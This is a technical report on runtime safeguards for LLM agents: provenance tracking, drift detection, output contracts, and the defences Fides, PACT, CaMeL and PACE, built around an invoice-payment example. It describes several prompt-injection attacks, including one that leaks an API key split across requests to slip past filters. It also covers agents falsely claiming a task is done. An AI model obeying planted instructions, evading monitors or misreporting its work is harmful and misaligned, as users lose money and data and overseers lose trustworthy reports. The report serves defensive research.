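# Provenance tracking, drift detection and output contracts as runtime safeguards for LLM agents

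## What the three safeguards check, and when

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools. These tools are ordinary software, such as a mailbox search, a database or a payment service. Some of them change things outside the program, so a wrong choice can send money or delete files before anyone has read what the model wrote. Developers therefore add safeguards that work while the agent runs. Provenance tracking records where the data behind an action came from. Drift detection measures how an agent's behaviour changes over time. Output contracts are machine-checkable conditions that a tool call or an answer must meet before it takes effect.

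### One invoice, three checks

According to Anthropic's documentation for the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the loop has four steps: the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete. A tool call is a request to a tool, consisting of the tool's name and its arguments. The trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, tool calls, results and outputs in one run.

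Suppose a user tells an agent to "pay this month's invoice from Alder Print". The agent searches the mailbox and finds an email with an invoice for €1,840 and a bank account number. It looks up Alder Print in the company's supplier register, which also holds an account number. Then it calls the payment tool with a recipient, an account number and an amount. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change the environment. The mailbox search and the register lookup are retrieval, and a mistake in either does little harm until the agent acts on it, so the payment is the call to guard.

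A provenance check traces the account number in that call to the email, which anyone could have sent, or to the register, which the company's staff maintain. A drift check compares the payment with last month's and might reveal that the agent used to take every account number from the register but now takes them from emails. A contract check tests the call against a written rule, such as one requiring a recorded approval for any payment above €1,000.

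These checks can give different results. If a fraudster sent the email and the invoice was for €800, the payment would satisfy the approval rule. If the agent had also copied account numbers from emails since its first day, drift detection would find no change, and only the provenance check could detect a problem.

The model receives the full conversation history on every call, including earlier tool calls and results, as GitHub's *The agent loop* explains for the Copilot command-line agent. When the model writes the payment call, its input therefore contains the user's request, the text of the email and the register entry. A plain log shows that all three were there, but not which one supplied the number.

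### Where the data came from

Provenance research is much older than LLM agents, and its common vocabulary comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes any history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a car. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, such as a person, an organisation or running software. The email, the register entry and the payment order are entities, and the search, the lookup and the payment call are activities. The user and the LLM agent are both agents in this sense. Delegation links them, because the user gives the LLM agent authority for the task but keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

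Relations record which entities an activity used, which it generated, and which entities derive from others. W3C warns that use does not imply derivation. For example, a painter may mix a paint that never reaches the canvas, and the painting does not derive from that paint. LLM agents raise this problem at every step, because the model takes in the whole history each time. The payment call therefore counts as having used every email in the conversation, and a record of use alone would link the payment to almost everything.

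Database researchers have drawn finer distinctions. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain them using an example travel portal with a table of agencies and a table of tours. A query for agencies that offer boat tours returns BayTours and its phone number.

- Where-provenance gives the location from which a value was copied. The phone number came from one cell, in BayTours' row of the agencies table.
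- Why-provenance gives the sets of source records that suffice to produce the result. BayTours offers boat tours to two destinations, so there are two such sets: the agency record with the Santa Cruz tour, or the agency record with the Monterey tour. Either is enough.
- How-provenance adds the way in which the records combine. With *a* for the agency record and *s* and *m* for the two tours, it is the polynomial *a·s + a·m*, where a product means "used together" and a sum means "alternatively".

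In the invoice example, where-provenance is the origin of the account number. Why-provenance is the set of records that together justify the payment (the user's request, the invoice, perhaps a delivery note). How-provenance is the calculation the agent used to get the amount it sent from an invoice total and a credit note.

Even in databases, two queries that always return the same rows can have different where-provenance. Cheney and colleagues give an example in which one query copies an agency's name from the agencies table and the other copies the identical name from the tours table. The same problem arises for an agent when the email and the register contain the same account number, because comparing the text cannot show which of them the model copied. The choice of source affects the result only when the two numbers differ.

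Software can trace a database query exactly because the query is a written formula, but a language model has no such formula to trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work on this problem and sorts the links in a provenance record by how they can be known. The software around the model can log that a step used one item and generated another. Whether an item shaped the agent's choice is a counterfactual claim, so someone has to infer it by replaying the run without the item, injecting faults, or tracking the flow of information through the run. Whether an item supports the choice is a judgement about content. An agent's own citations are the weakest evidence, since a model can cite a passage it did not use.

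Influence and support don't always coincide. A false entry in an agent's memory may cause a payment without justifying it. Wang and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants an auditable agent should keep logging at the level of single steps and use the budget for tools to replay runs and a protocol for human annotation. They argue that logging in more detail, which is the usual instinct, cannot produce the missing links.

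Their survey covers 71 works, found by following citations from fifteen starting points. They screened the works jointly, without an independent second coder. Seventeen of the works are preprints that have not been peer reviewed, and many of these concern runtime enforcement, the area most relevant to this report. Among the 71 works, they found no benchmark that tests a complete provenance chain, meaning the recorded links from an action or output back to everything it derived from. They also found that few systems use detailed provenance for more than one purpose, such as both blocking actions and auditing them.

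### Explaining an action and stopping one

Relations in the W3C model have past-tense names because they describe what has happened. An auditor can use such a record next quarter to understand the Alder Print payment, but the record cannot stop the payment from being made.

A runtime monitor (a component outside the agent that observes its actions as they happen and may block them) can stop the payment only after the model proposes the call and before the tool executes it. Provenance is useful there only if the monitor can get the data's origin in time. Cheney and colleagues distinguish eager tracing, which carries annotations along as the data moves, from lazy tracing, which reconstructs the origin when someone needs it. Eager tracing uses time and storage on every run. Lazy tracing uses neither until the origin is needed, but it fails if the source data is gone by then.

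Both designs exist for agents. The research systems Fides and PACT label data and carry the labels through the run, so that a monitor can identify which sources may influence a payment. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a guardrail that instead starts from each call the agent proposes and searches the user's request, the tool documentation and the earlier tool results for evidence supporting it. If the evidence is missing, the guardrail can block the call and ask the user to confirm.

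Provenance records are also useful for later audits. If an investigator learns in June that a fraudster has had access to a supplier's email account since March, they can use the provenance chain to identify every payment that drew on those emails. But the audit is only as reliable as the log, and the descriptions of the systems in Wang and colleagues' survey do not mention signing or any other protection against later changes, so an auditor has to trust whoever holds the trace.

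### Change over time

Measuring drift requires a reference point. Goal drift is movement away from the goal the agent was given at the start. For example, an agent told to pay only invoices due this week may, by the sixtieth email, be paying any invoice a supplier has marked urgent. Drift from a rule is a rise in the share of violations, such as payments without an order number going from one in a hundred to one in ten. Drift from earlier behaviour is a change between periods, such as last month and this month, and can be measured without judging which was better.

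A developer can set up a baseline comparison without defining good behaviour, but an agent that was careless from the start will look stable. The comparison will raise an alarm if an agent improves, or if its suppliers all change banks.

The time scale of drift also varies. Within one session, mostly the conversation changes, growing longer and filling with other people's text. Over many weeks, the model, its instructions, its tools and the work people give it may change too, and it then takes statistical tests to tell a real shift from ordinary variation. In either case, drift is a property of a series of actions, so a detector usually needs several odd payments before it can report anything, and by then the money has been sent. Agent-Sentry, one of the systems in the survey, takes an intermediate approach by checking each tool call against a baseline before it runs. It limits the call according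 to the user's intent and the behaviour it has learned from earlier runs.

### Written rules

The idea of a contract between pieces of software comes from Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel around it. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) introduces the idea with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each party's obligation benefits the other, and if the package weighs 9 kilograms, the courier has no obligation to the client.

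In software, a precondition must hold before a routine runs, and the caller is responsible for meeting it. For the payment tool, a precondition might be that the account number matches the supplier register. A postcondition must hold when the routine finishes, and the routine is responsible for meeting it. An example might be that the ledger has exactly one new entry, for the right amount. An invariant must hold before and after every operation, but not necessarily during one. An example might be that the account balance stays above a reserve.

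The scheme also assigns fault. In Meyer's account, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller (here, the agent), and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine (here, the payment tool). When an action is irreversible, the precondition has to catch most errors, because the postcondition is checked only after the transfer.

Some of Meyer's advice does not apply to agents. He regarded a violated condition as evidence of a bug, treated run-time checking mainly as a debugging aid that programmers could switch off, and argued against duplicate checks because a well-written caller already guarantees the precondition. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will meet a condition, so an output contract for an agent has to stay on, and the code that enforces it has to sit outside the model.

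His warning about concurrency, however, applies directly to agents. A caller may confirm that a queue has room and then find it full because another program added an item in between. Similarly, two agents that pay from the same account can each verify the balance and then together overdraw the account.

Many contracts check only the pending call. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most rule-based guardrails for agents do the same and have no access to the history of the run. Such a guardrail can enforce "no payment above €1,000 without approval" if the approval is one of the arguments, but it can't enforce "never pay the same invoice twice" because that depends on earlier calls. In general, the rules a monitor can enforce depend on how much of the trace it keeps.

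### Code, judges and their errors

Developers can check some conditions with ordinary code, and for others they use an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether an action or answer meets a criterion. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check whether the disclosure was on time by comparing two dates, which takes microseconds. Whether a conflict is material depends on meaning, so developers use a judge, which takes seconds and costs money on each call. Someone has to assign each part of a rule to code or to a judge, and the rule works only if every assignment is right. If each assignment has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five parts of a five-part rule will be assigned correctly only about 77% of the time.

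Two numbers describe how well either kind of check performs. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that a safeguard lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of good cases that it stops or flags. Neither tells an operator how many alerts are worth reading, because that also depends on how common bad cases are. If *m* is the miss rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the share of actions that are bad, then the share of alerts that are genuine is

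(1 − *m*)*b* / ((1 − *m*)*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

*StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene against misbehaving agents, calculates the share of alerts that are genuine for a test set in which 8.1% of cases were bad. An LLM judge missed 4.6% of the bad cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, so about 60% of its alerts were genuine. A guard that matched fixed patterns missed 14% of the bad cases and flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alerts were genuine. If only 1% of cases were bad, about 15% of the judge's alerts would be genuine.

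Adding a judge to pattern-based rules can catch more dangerous actions, but it can also raise more false alarms. In *AgentTrust* (2026), published in May, the rules alone missed 5.4% of dangerous actions and stopped 2.3% of safe ones. Adding a judge to review everything the rules had not blocked cut the miss rate to 0.8% but raised the false alarm rate to 9.0%, largely because the judge lacked information about the project's policies and erred towards caution. A second paper with the same name, *AgentTrust* (2026), published in June, let the judge escalate a case only when its confidence was high. On a set of 630 actions, the miss rate fell from 6.1% to 0.9% while the false alarm rate stayed at 2.1%. On attacks that depended mainly on intent, the rules classified 48.1% correctly and the judges about 84%.

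How well a safeguard works depends a good deal on whether the bad action has a fixed form that a rule can describe. A badly chosen pattern can be worse than none. The monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes no LLM calls and takes a median of 7 microseconds per trace, but one of its layers, which checked for suspicious numbers, mistakenly flagged list numbering and dates. Only 24% of the answers that layer withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of answers overall.

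A system that uses both code checks and an LLM judge also needs a rule for which one prevails when they disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a rejection by code override a judge's approval, and never the reverse. This protects against a lenient judge only on matters that code can test.

### Kinds of poor decision

A low miss rate on one kind of mistake is no guarantee on another. The following kinds differ enough to need separate names.

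| Kind of poor decision | What it would look like with the invoice |
|---|---|
| Acting on planted instructions | The email contains a hidden line telling the agent to pay a different account, and the agent complies. |
| Inventing a value | The agent finds no account number and makes up a plausible one. |
| Guessing at an unclear request | Two Alder Print invoices are open, and the agent picks one without asking. |
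| Breaking a rule | The agent pays €1,840 without the approval that company policy requires. |
| Gradual change | Over some weeks the agent stops consulting the supplier register. |
| A bad judgement on good data | Every figure is correct, but the agent pays three weeks early and leaves too little for wages. |
| Failing to act | The due date passes and the agent has paid nothing. |

The categories overlap, and one payment can fall under several. An attacker does not need to plant an instruction. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate route, and their examples include attacker-supplied values for financial parameters. An invoice with a false account number and no hidden command is of this type. It belongs beside planted instructions because the remedy for both begins with the source.

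Inventing a value and guessing between values are easy to confuse from the outside. An invented account number has no source in the trace, whereas a guess between two open invoices does, and the fault is that the agent chose when the user's words left the choice open. She et al. treat these as separate failures and add a third, choosing the wrong tool, such as sending money to someone when the user wanted to request it, which is a bad judgement on good data in the table above.

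A monitor that runs only when the agent calls a tool can easily miss a failure to act, because there is no call to check. The problem is worse when the agent falsely reports that it has paid an invoice. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured such false reports on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. They made up 3% of failures in the telecom tasks and 45–48% in the domains where only the agent could operate the tools. LLM judges detected them poorly, with no combination of judge and prompt scoring above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers that weight words by rarity reached 0.83. For high-stakes uses, the paper recommends comparing the agent's claim directly with the state of the environment, which for an invoice means checking the ledger.

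## Fides and PACT: tracking which sources may influence an action

A supplier's email reaches the model as plain text, in the same input as the user's request, and the model may treat a sentence in either one as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material the model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in an email, web page or file that the agent will fetch during its work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The agent has permission to read and send mail, so its access rights do not prevent the theft.

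### Filters on text

Costa and colleagues argue that filtering incoming text for instructions, or training a model to ignore planted ones, only makes an attack less likely to succeed. An attacker who can try many wordings needs only one that passes. Some attacks also contain nothing suspicious. A filter can't determine from the words "our bank details have changed" whether the new account belongs to Alder Print, because honest suppliers write the same thing. Developers often ask a person to confirm actions, but people who have to confirm many of them grow tired and stop checking.

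Filtering the agent's final answer works even less well, because the damage happens in a tool call. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in a web page's description tag, which many assistants load automatically to preview a link. The user asked only for a summary of the page, but the hidden instruction was to make a web request with the user's API key (a password for software) in the address, supposedly to check connectivity. In 480 runs, the agent leaked data about 89% of the time, and checks on its output missed 95% of the successful attacks. When the attacker split the secret across several requests, a measure of leakage per request fell by 73%, enough to get past simple data-loss filters.

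The 89% comes from an easy target, an agent running on a small 2024 model (qwen2.5:7b) with the secret in plain view and almost no system prompt. A stronger model would probably leak less often, but its final answer would still be the wrong place to look for leaks.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, cite a report by OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol has a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. Their own experiments show why this may not be enough. In one, the attacker invited an agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The agent wrote someone's private health information into it, because it did not recognise ordinary collaboration as a request for data. The defence under test was a prompt telling the model to check identity and consent in fixed steps. Three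 attacks of this kind, none using prompt injection, extracted 43.8–75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9–3.0% for older attacks.

If the model decides whether a protection applies, an attacker can try to manipulate that decision. Shim and colleagues moved the decision into code that intercepts every attempt to write or share data, and leakage fell to between 0 and 3.3%. Part of their check still relies on a model, which compares the protected records with the proposed output but is not given the conversation.

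### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and where it may go, regardless of its content. Its basic structure comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). A lattice here is a set of labels, ordered from less to more restrictive, in which any two labels have a join. The join, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A result computed from two inputs gets the join of their labels. Software can therefore label a result without analyzing its content, and paraphrasing a text does not make its label less restrictive.

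Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data.

- The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an outsider could have influenced the data. Mixing the two gives T ⊔ U = U.
- The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and the join keeps only the names on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read the supplier register, and Ben, Chen and Dora may read an email, only Ben and Chen may read a note that draws on both.

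Code around each tool labels what the tool returns, labeling each field separately where possible. In an email, for example, the mail server may have authenticated the sender's address, but the body could contain anything. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally count as trusted.

Just before a tool call runs, ordinary code compares these labels with the developer's rules. An integrity rule lets a consequential call through only if the call and its arguments are trusted. A confidentiality rule lets a call send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. The confidentiality rule alone does not stop an injected instruction, but it limits the harm because a hijacked agent can send data only to people allowed to read it.

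Both rules would block the web request in the Silent Egress attack, provided someone had labelled the API key as private. An untrusted page triggers the request, and the attacker is not allowed to read the key. Splitting the key would not help the attacker, because each piece carries the key's label.

The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data that the agent passes along, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If an agent books a public meeting room only when a confidential file mentions a merger, the booking reveals that the file mentions one, even though the agent shared none of its text. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

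### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Since nobody can trace which inputs a language model used, the simplest safe choice is to give its output the join of the labels on everything it has read. But after the agent reads one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, even an argument it copied straight from the user's request. In the invoice example, the integrity rule would block the payment even if the account number came from the register.

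Fides reduces this problem by not showing the email to the model. The planner is the part of the agent that controls what the model sees and turns the model's replies into tool calls. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares each field's label with the label of the conversation so far. If a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the planner stores it in memory and shows the model only a variable name, while other fields stay visible. The model can use the variable name as an argument, and the planner fills in the content, with its original label, just before the call.

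For tasks that require a model to read the hidden text, Fides has a second, quarantined model with no tools, an idea from Simon Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern. The quarantined model answers a question about a hidden variable, and the planner stores the answer in another hidden variable. The planner can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, and record the format in the label. A yes or no gives an attacker only one bit of influence, so a rule may allow it where it would reject free text.

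Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. Fides can do it in five steps:

1. Read the emails and store their text in a hidden variable.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, yes or no.
3. Show that answer to the main model.
4. If it is yes, have the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
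5. Create the event from that variable, which the main model never reads.

The same method works for the Alder Print invoice. The main model gets the account number from the register, while the quarantined model extracts the amount from the email. A rule can then require a trusted account number. The right rule for the amount is less clear, because requiring a trusted amount means the agent can never pay an emailed invoice on its own, while allowing an untrusted one lets a fraudster change €1,840 to €18,400. Fides can enforce either rule, but a person has to choose, and an output contract such as the approval limit would have to cover the remaining risk.

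The quarantined model is itself vulnerable to injection. For example, a planted line might make it return an empty summary, which the planner would pass on.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a related design that separates control flow (which tools may run and in what order) from data flow (the values that pass between tools). A privileged model fixes the control flow by writing a plan in code from the user's request, and a quarantined model processes the untrusted data that tools return. Untrusted content enters only as data flow, so an instruction in an email, whether planted or legitimate, cannot add a step. The design therefore suits requests whose possible steps follow from the user's own words.

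### What Fides cost in completed tasks

The standard test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat application Slack. It has 97 user tasks and a set of injection tasks, each of which gives an attacker a goal. Code checks whether the agent completed the user's task, achieved the attacker's goal, or did both.

Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three set-ups: without a defence, with labels and rules but no hidden variables, and with the full Fides planner and rules. The table shows the share of user tasks the model completed in each without an attack.

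| Environment | No defence | Labels and rules only | Fides with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four environments fell from 84% to 42% with labels alone and rose to 50% with Fides. Travel was the exception because the rules let many of its tools run on untrusted data, so hiding that data did not help, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled them better and raised travel completion from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, and a current model would probably fail fewer tasks by mishandling variables.

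A better model cannot complete the tasks that the rules block by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids. According to Costa and colleagues, the right steps depend on what the agent reads during the task in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, but only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks.

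After the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against the undefended agent. None succeeded with the rules on. With the variables but no rules, 21 succeeded, because the model was free to open a hidden variable and read it. The zero is partly a result of the test setup, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real deployment has no such list of attacked fields, and a field wrongly labelled as trusted would let an attack through.

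Hiding data can also affect decisions when there is no attack. One user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. Fides hid the untrusted subject lines, so the model had only amounts and dates to go on. It flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo counted this as a success and the agent broke no rules, but it had acted on only part of the evidence.

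Fides also takes more time and uses more tokens, because each question to the quarantined model is another model call. Costa and colleagues did not optimise for either.

### PACT: a label for each argument

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, use the example of a request to summarise a web page and email the summary to boss@company.com. The page has to influence the body of the email, which summarises it, but must not influence the recipient. A monitor that gives each tool a single trust requirement either blocks the legitimate email or allows a hijacked one. They propose PACT, a runtime monitor from May 2026 that checks each argument of a tool call separately.

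The PACT paper counts Fides among the monitors that judge a whole call, which isn't quite fair. Costa and colleagues describe a Fides rule for sending messages that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted body. However, this works only while the untrusted text stays hidden from the model. Once the model has read that text, Fides treats every argument the model writes as untrusted. PACT lets the model read the text and then works out where each argument came from.

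PACT gives every value *v* a tag with three parts:

π(*v*) = ⟨O(*v*), τ(*v*), B(*v*)⟩

O is the set of sources that contributed to the value. τ is its trust level, on a scale that runs from TRUSTED through USER and TOOL_OUTPUT down to EXTERNAL. B is the set of open obligations, meaning conditions that someone or something still has to meet, such as a confirmation. When the agent combines two values, their tags merge:

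merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

The result keeps every source and every open obligation, and is only as trusted as its least trusted part.

Each tool has a contract that assigns a role to every argument. A recipient, a web address or a bank account is a target, for instance, and the text of a message is content. Other roles cover commands, credentials, selectors and control settings. Before the call runs, PACT makes three checks on each argument:

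1. The value's trust level is at least the minimum for that argument, τ(*v*) ≥ τ_min.
2. None of its sources is on the argument's forbidden list F, so O(*v*) ∩ F = ∅.
3. All its obligations have been met, both those in its tag and the set R that the contract adds, so B(*v*) ∪ R ⊆ Discharged.

If any argument fails a check, PACT blocks the call. The most detailed contracts can name a trusted procedure that may resolve a particular failure. The resulting certificate is valid only for that failure and for the roles it names, and the value keeps its original sources.

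Suppose the user wants the email to open with "As discussed on Monday" and then quote the page. The opening has the tag ⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩ and the quotation has ⟨{web}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩, so the whole body has ⟨{user, web}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩. The contract accepts external content in the body, forbids no sources there and adds no obligations, so the body passes. The recipient must have a trust level of at least USER and must not come from the web. The address boss@company.com has the tag ⟨{user}, USER, ∅⟩, which meets both conditions, so the email goes out.

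Now suppose the page contains an instruction for the agent to write to a different address. The body passes as before. The recipient has the tag ⟨{web}, EXTERNAL, ∅⟩, which fails the checks on trust and sources, so PACT blocks the call.

The source check matters most when data passes through several tools. If the agent first runs a web page through a reformatting tool, the result may have the higher trust level TOOL_OUTPUT, but its set of sources still includes the web. In a controlled test, PACT stopped every attack when it tracked sources across steps and 80% of attacks when it did not.

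This depends on correct tags and contracts, and in practice PACT has to infer both. It drafts contracts from the names and descriptions of tools and arguments, so an argument named "recipient" becomes a target. To find a value's source, it looks for an exact match in earlier text, then for simple transformations, and finally uses an LLM classifier. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right provenance 77.4% of the time. PACT still stopped 88% of attacks when half the roles were wrong at random, but only 40% when every target was mislabelled as content.

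Fan and colleagues ran PACT, Fides and CaMeL on AgentDojo with five models. In each cell, the first figure is the number of attacks out of 27 that succeeded, converted from the paper's percentages, and the second is the share of harmless tasks completed.

| Model | No defence | Fides | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 2; 20.6% | 3; 19.6% | 0; 11.3% | 0; 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 3; 60.8% | 4; 59.8% | 0; 29.9% | 0; 45.4% |
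| Qwen-max | 1; 46.4% | 1; 50.5% | 0; 29.9% | 0; 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1; 46.4% | 1; 48.5% | 0; 28.9% | 0; 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3; 59.8% | 3; 55.7% | 0; 30.9% | 0; 46.4% |

PACT completed 7 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL. Compared with no defence, it prevented one to three successful attacks per model but completed 2 to 15 percentage points fewer tasks. So few attacks succeeded without a defence that the table provides little evidence of how PACT would perform under heavier attack. The paper also contradicts itself on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, where the text gives a security rate of 96.3%, equivalent to one successful attack on each. The results for Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini are only of historical interest, since both models date from 2024.

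The checks add little delay, with 99% of them taking less than 272 microseconds. In a seven-day trial with 280 calls, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls. Setting up the contracts beforehand took 75 minutes. PACT did much worse on Agent-SafetyBench, a broader benchmark that includes harms unrelated to the origin of data, where it missed about 25% of the unsafe cases and blocked about 61% of the harmless ones.

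### Influence that leaves no text in the call

An email can change what an agent does without supplying any of the tool call's arguments. Suppose a supplier writes that deliveries will stop unless it receives payment today, and the agent pays three weeks early. PACT would allow the payment because the account number comes from the register and the amount from the purchase order. Fides would block the payment if the main model had read the email. But if the model had seen only a yes-or-no answer to "is this urgent?", a rule that accepts such answers would allow it.

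In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to detect this kind of influence with NeuroTaint, which analyses the trace after a run. It builds a graph of how data moved between steps, including through the agent's memory. It saves source labels alongside stored text, so a note that the agent saves on Monday can still be traced to its source when the agent retrieves it on Thursday. For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint first searches the arguments for content from each untrusted source. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then overlapping text, then passages with a similar meaning.

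If NeuroTaint finds none, it tests whether the source influenced the decision. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing, and asks an LLM judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the judge answers no, NeuroTaint reports an influence. However, the judge only predicts what the agent would have done, and NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time. If two emails each gave the agent enough reason to pay early, it would still pay early with either one replaced, and the test could miss both.

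Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of them with real influence from an untrusted source. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the cases with real influence and raised false alarms on 8% of the rest. It found 37 of the 40 cases that needed the judge's test. Their adaptation of Fides for the benchmark missed 46% and raised false alarms on 53%. However, that version mainly checked whether a path existed from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, which is not how Fides decides whether to block a call.

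With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the intended cases. The researchers say stronger models often stop before making the harmful call, so this figure combines NeuroTaint's misses with cases where the agent behaved well. The audit takes an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, but it runs after the agent has acted, so it can't stop a payment.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each call before it runs and avoids much of the problem of tracing the model's reasoning. One check follows declared data flows from untrusted or secret sources to the pending action and tries to cut any unsafe path, usually by blocking the call. It detects known secrets in common encodings, but not in paraphrase, translation or fragments. The other check compares the call's effects with a permission that software derives from the user's authenticated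 request. The permission limits the resource, the arguments and the budget, among other things, and nothing the model writes can widen it. If an email persuades the agent to pay a stranger, this check can block the payment without tracing it to the email, because the user never authorised paying the stranger. A payment the user requested would probably pass, even if an email caused the agent to make it too early.

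Most of PACE's benefit comes from the permission check. In a test on selected AgentDojo cases with Qwen-3.8-27B, each check alone stopped every attack, but the path check reduced completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the permission check reduced them only to 64.6%. The possibility that untrusted data could reach an action is a poor reason to block it unless the monitor also checks what the user authorised.

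Li and colleagues also ran the full AgentDojo benchmark with 2026 models and reported results for the most successful group of attacks on each. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded every time against gpt-5.6-luna and 99.8% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PACE reduced these rates to 8.1% and 5.1%, and lowered the task completion rate by less than 2 percentage points. With CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks on gpt-5.6-luna still succeeded, and the model completed 57.0% of the tasks, compared with 72.1% under PACE. The version of PACE in these tests can restore a call that the path check has blocked, so it lacks the full guarantee that the paper proves for a stricter version.

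Results for Fides vary widely between research groups. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, Li and colleagues found that attacks on gpt-5.6-luna succeeded 23.8% of the time with Fides and 4.8% without any defence. Costa and colleagues had labels and rules prepared for the benchmark they used, and Fides is unlikely to perform better than its labels and rules allow.

Tests with attackers who adapt to the defence suggest that checks in code outside the model resist attacks better than checks the model performs itself, but the tests are small. In one, an adaptive search against PACE succeeded on none of 30 targets, compared with 21 of 30 without a defence.

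### False data from trusted sources, and mistakes without an attacker

An integrity label records who could have influenced a piece of data, not whether the data is true. If a clerk mistypes Alder Print's account number in the supplier register, or a fraudster talks the clerk into changing it, Fides and PACT will both accept the wrong number because the register is labeled as trusted. A developer could label the register as untrusted, but then the agent would have no acceptable source for any account number. PACT also allows false or harmful text in arguments meant for outside content, so a misleading web page can still produce a misleading summary.

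These systems also don't check whether a permitted action is wise. Costa and colleagues point out that models misread requests and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trusted. An agent may satisfy every data-flow rule and still pick the wrong one of two open invoices in the register, or pay on the wrong day. Fan and colleagues likewise exclude from PACT's guarantee cases where the model chooses a dangerous tool and fills in trusted values.

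Fides and PACT treat invented values differently. If the agent makes up an account number before it has read anything untrusted, Fides labels the number as trusted because everything in the model's input was trusted. PACT searches earlier text for the number, finds no source, and should give it a low trust level, which would block a payment to that account. PACT is designed to stop attacks, but this search can also catch honest mistakes. Catching them is the main purpose of ProvenanceGuard, a guardrail that checks what evidence supports each action.

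## ProvenanceGuard: asking what evidence supports an action

An agent can misread a request, copy a figure wrongly or fill a gap in the user's instructions with a guess, even when no one is attacking it. She et al. at Carnegie Mellon University built ProvenanceGuard to catch such mistakes before a tool call runs. They call any action that departs from the user's intent "misaligned", a word that often has a narrower meaning. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about permission checks in a coding agent, uses it for a model that pursues a goal of its own.

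### Three checks on a proposed call

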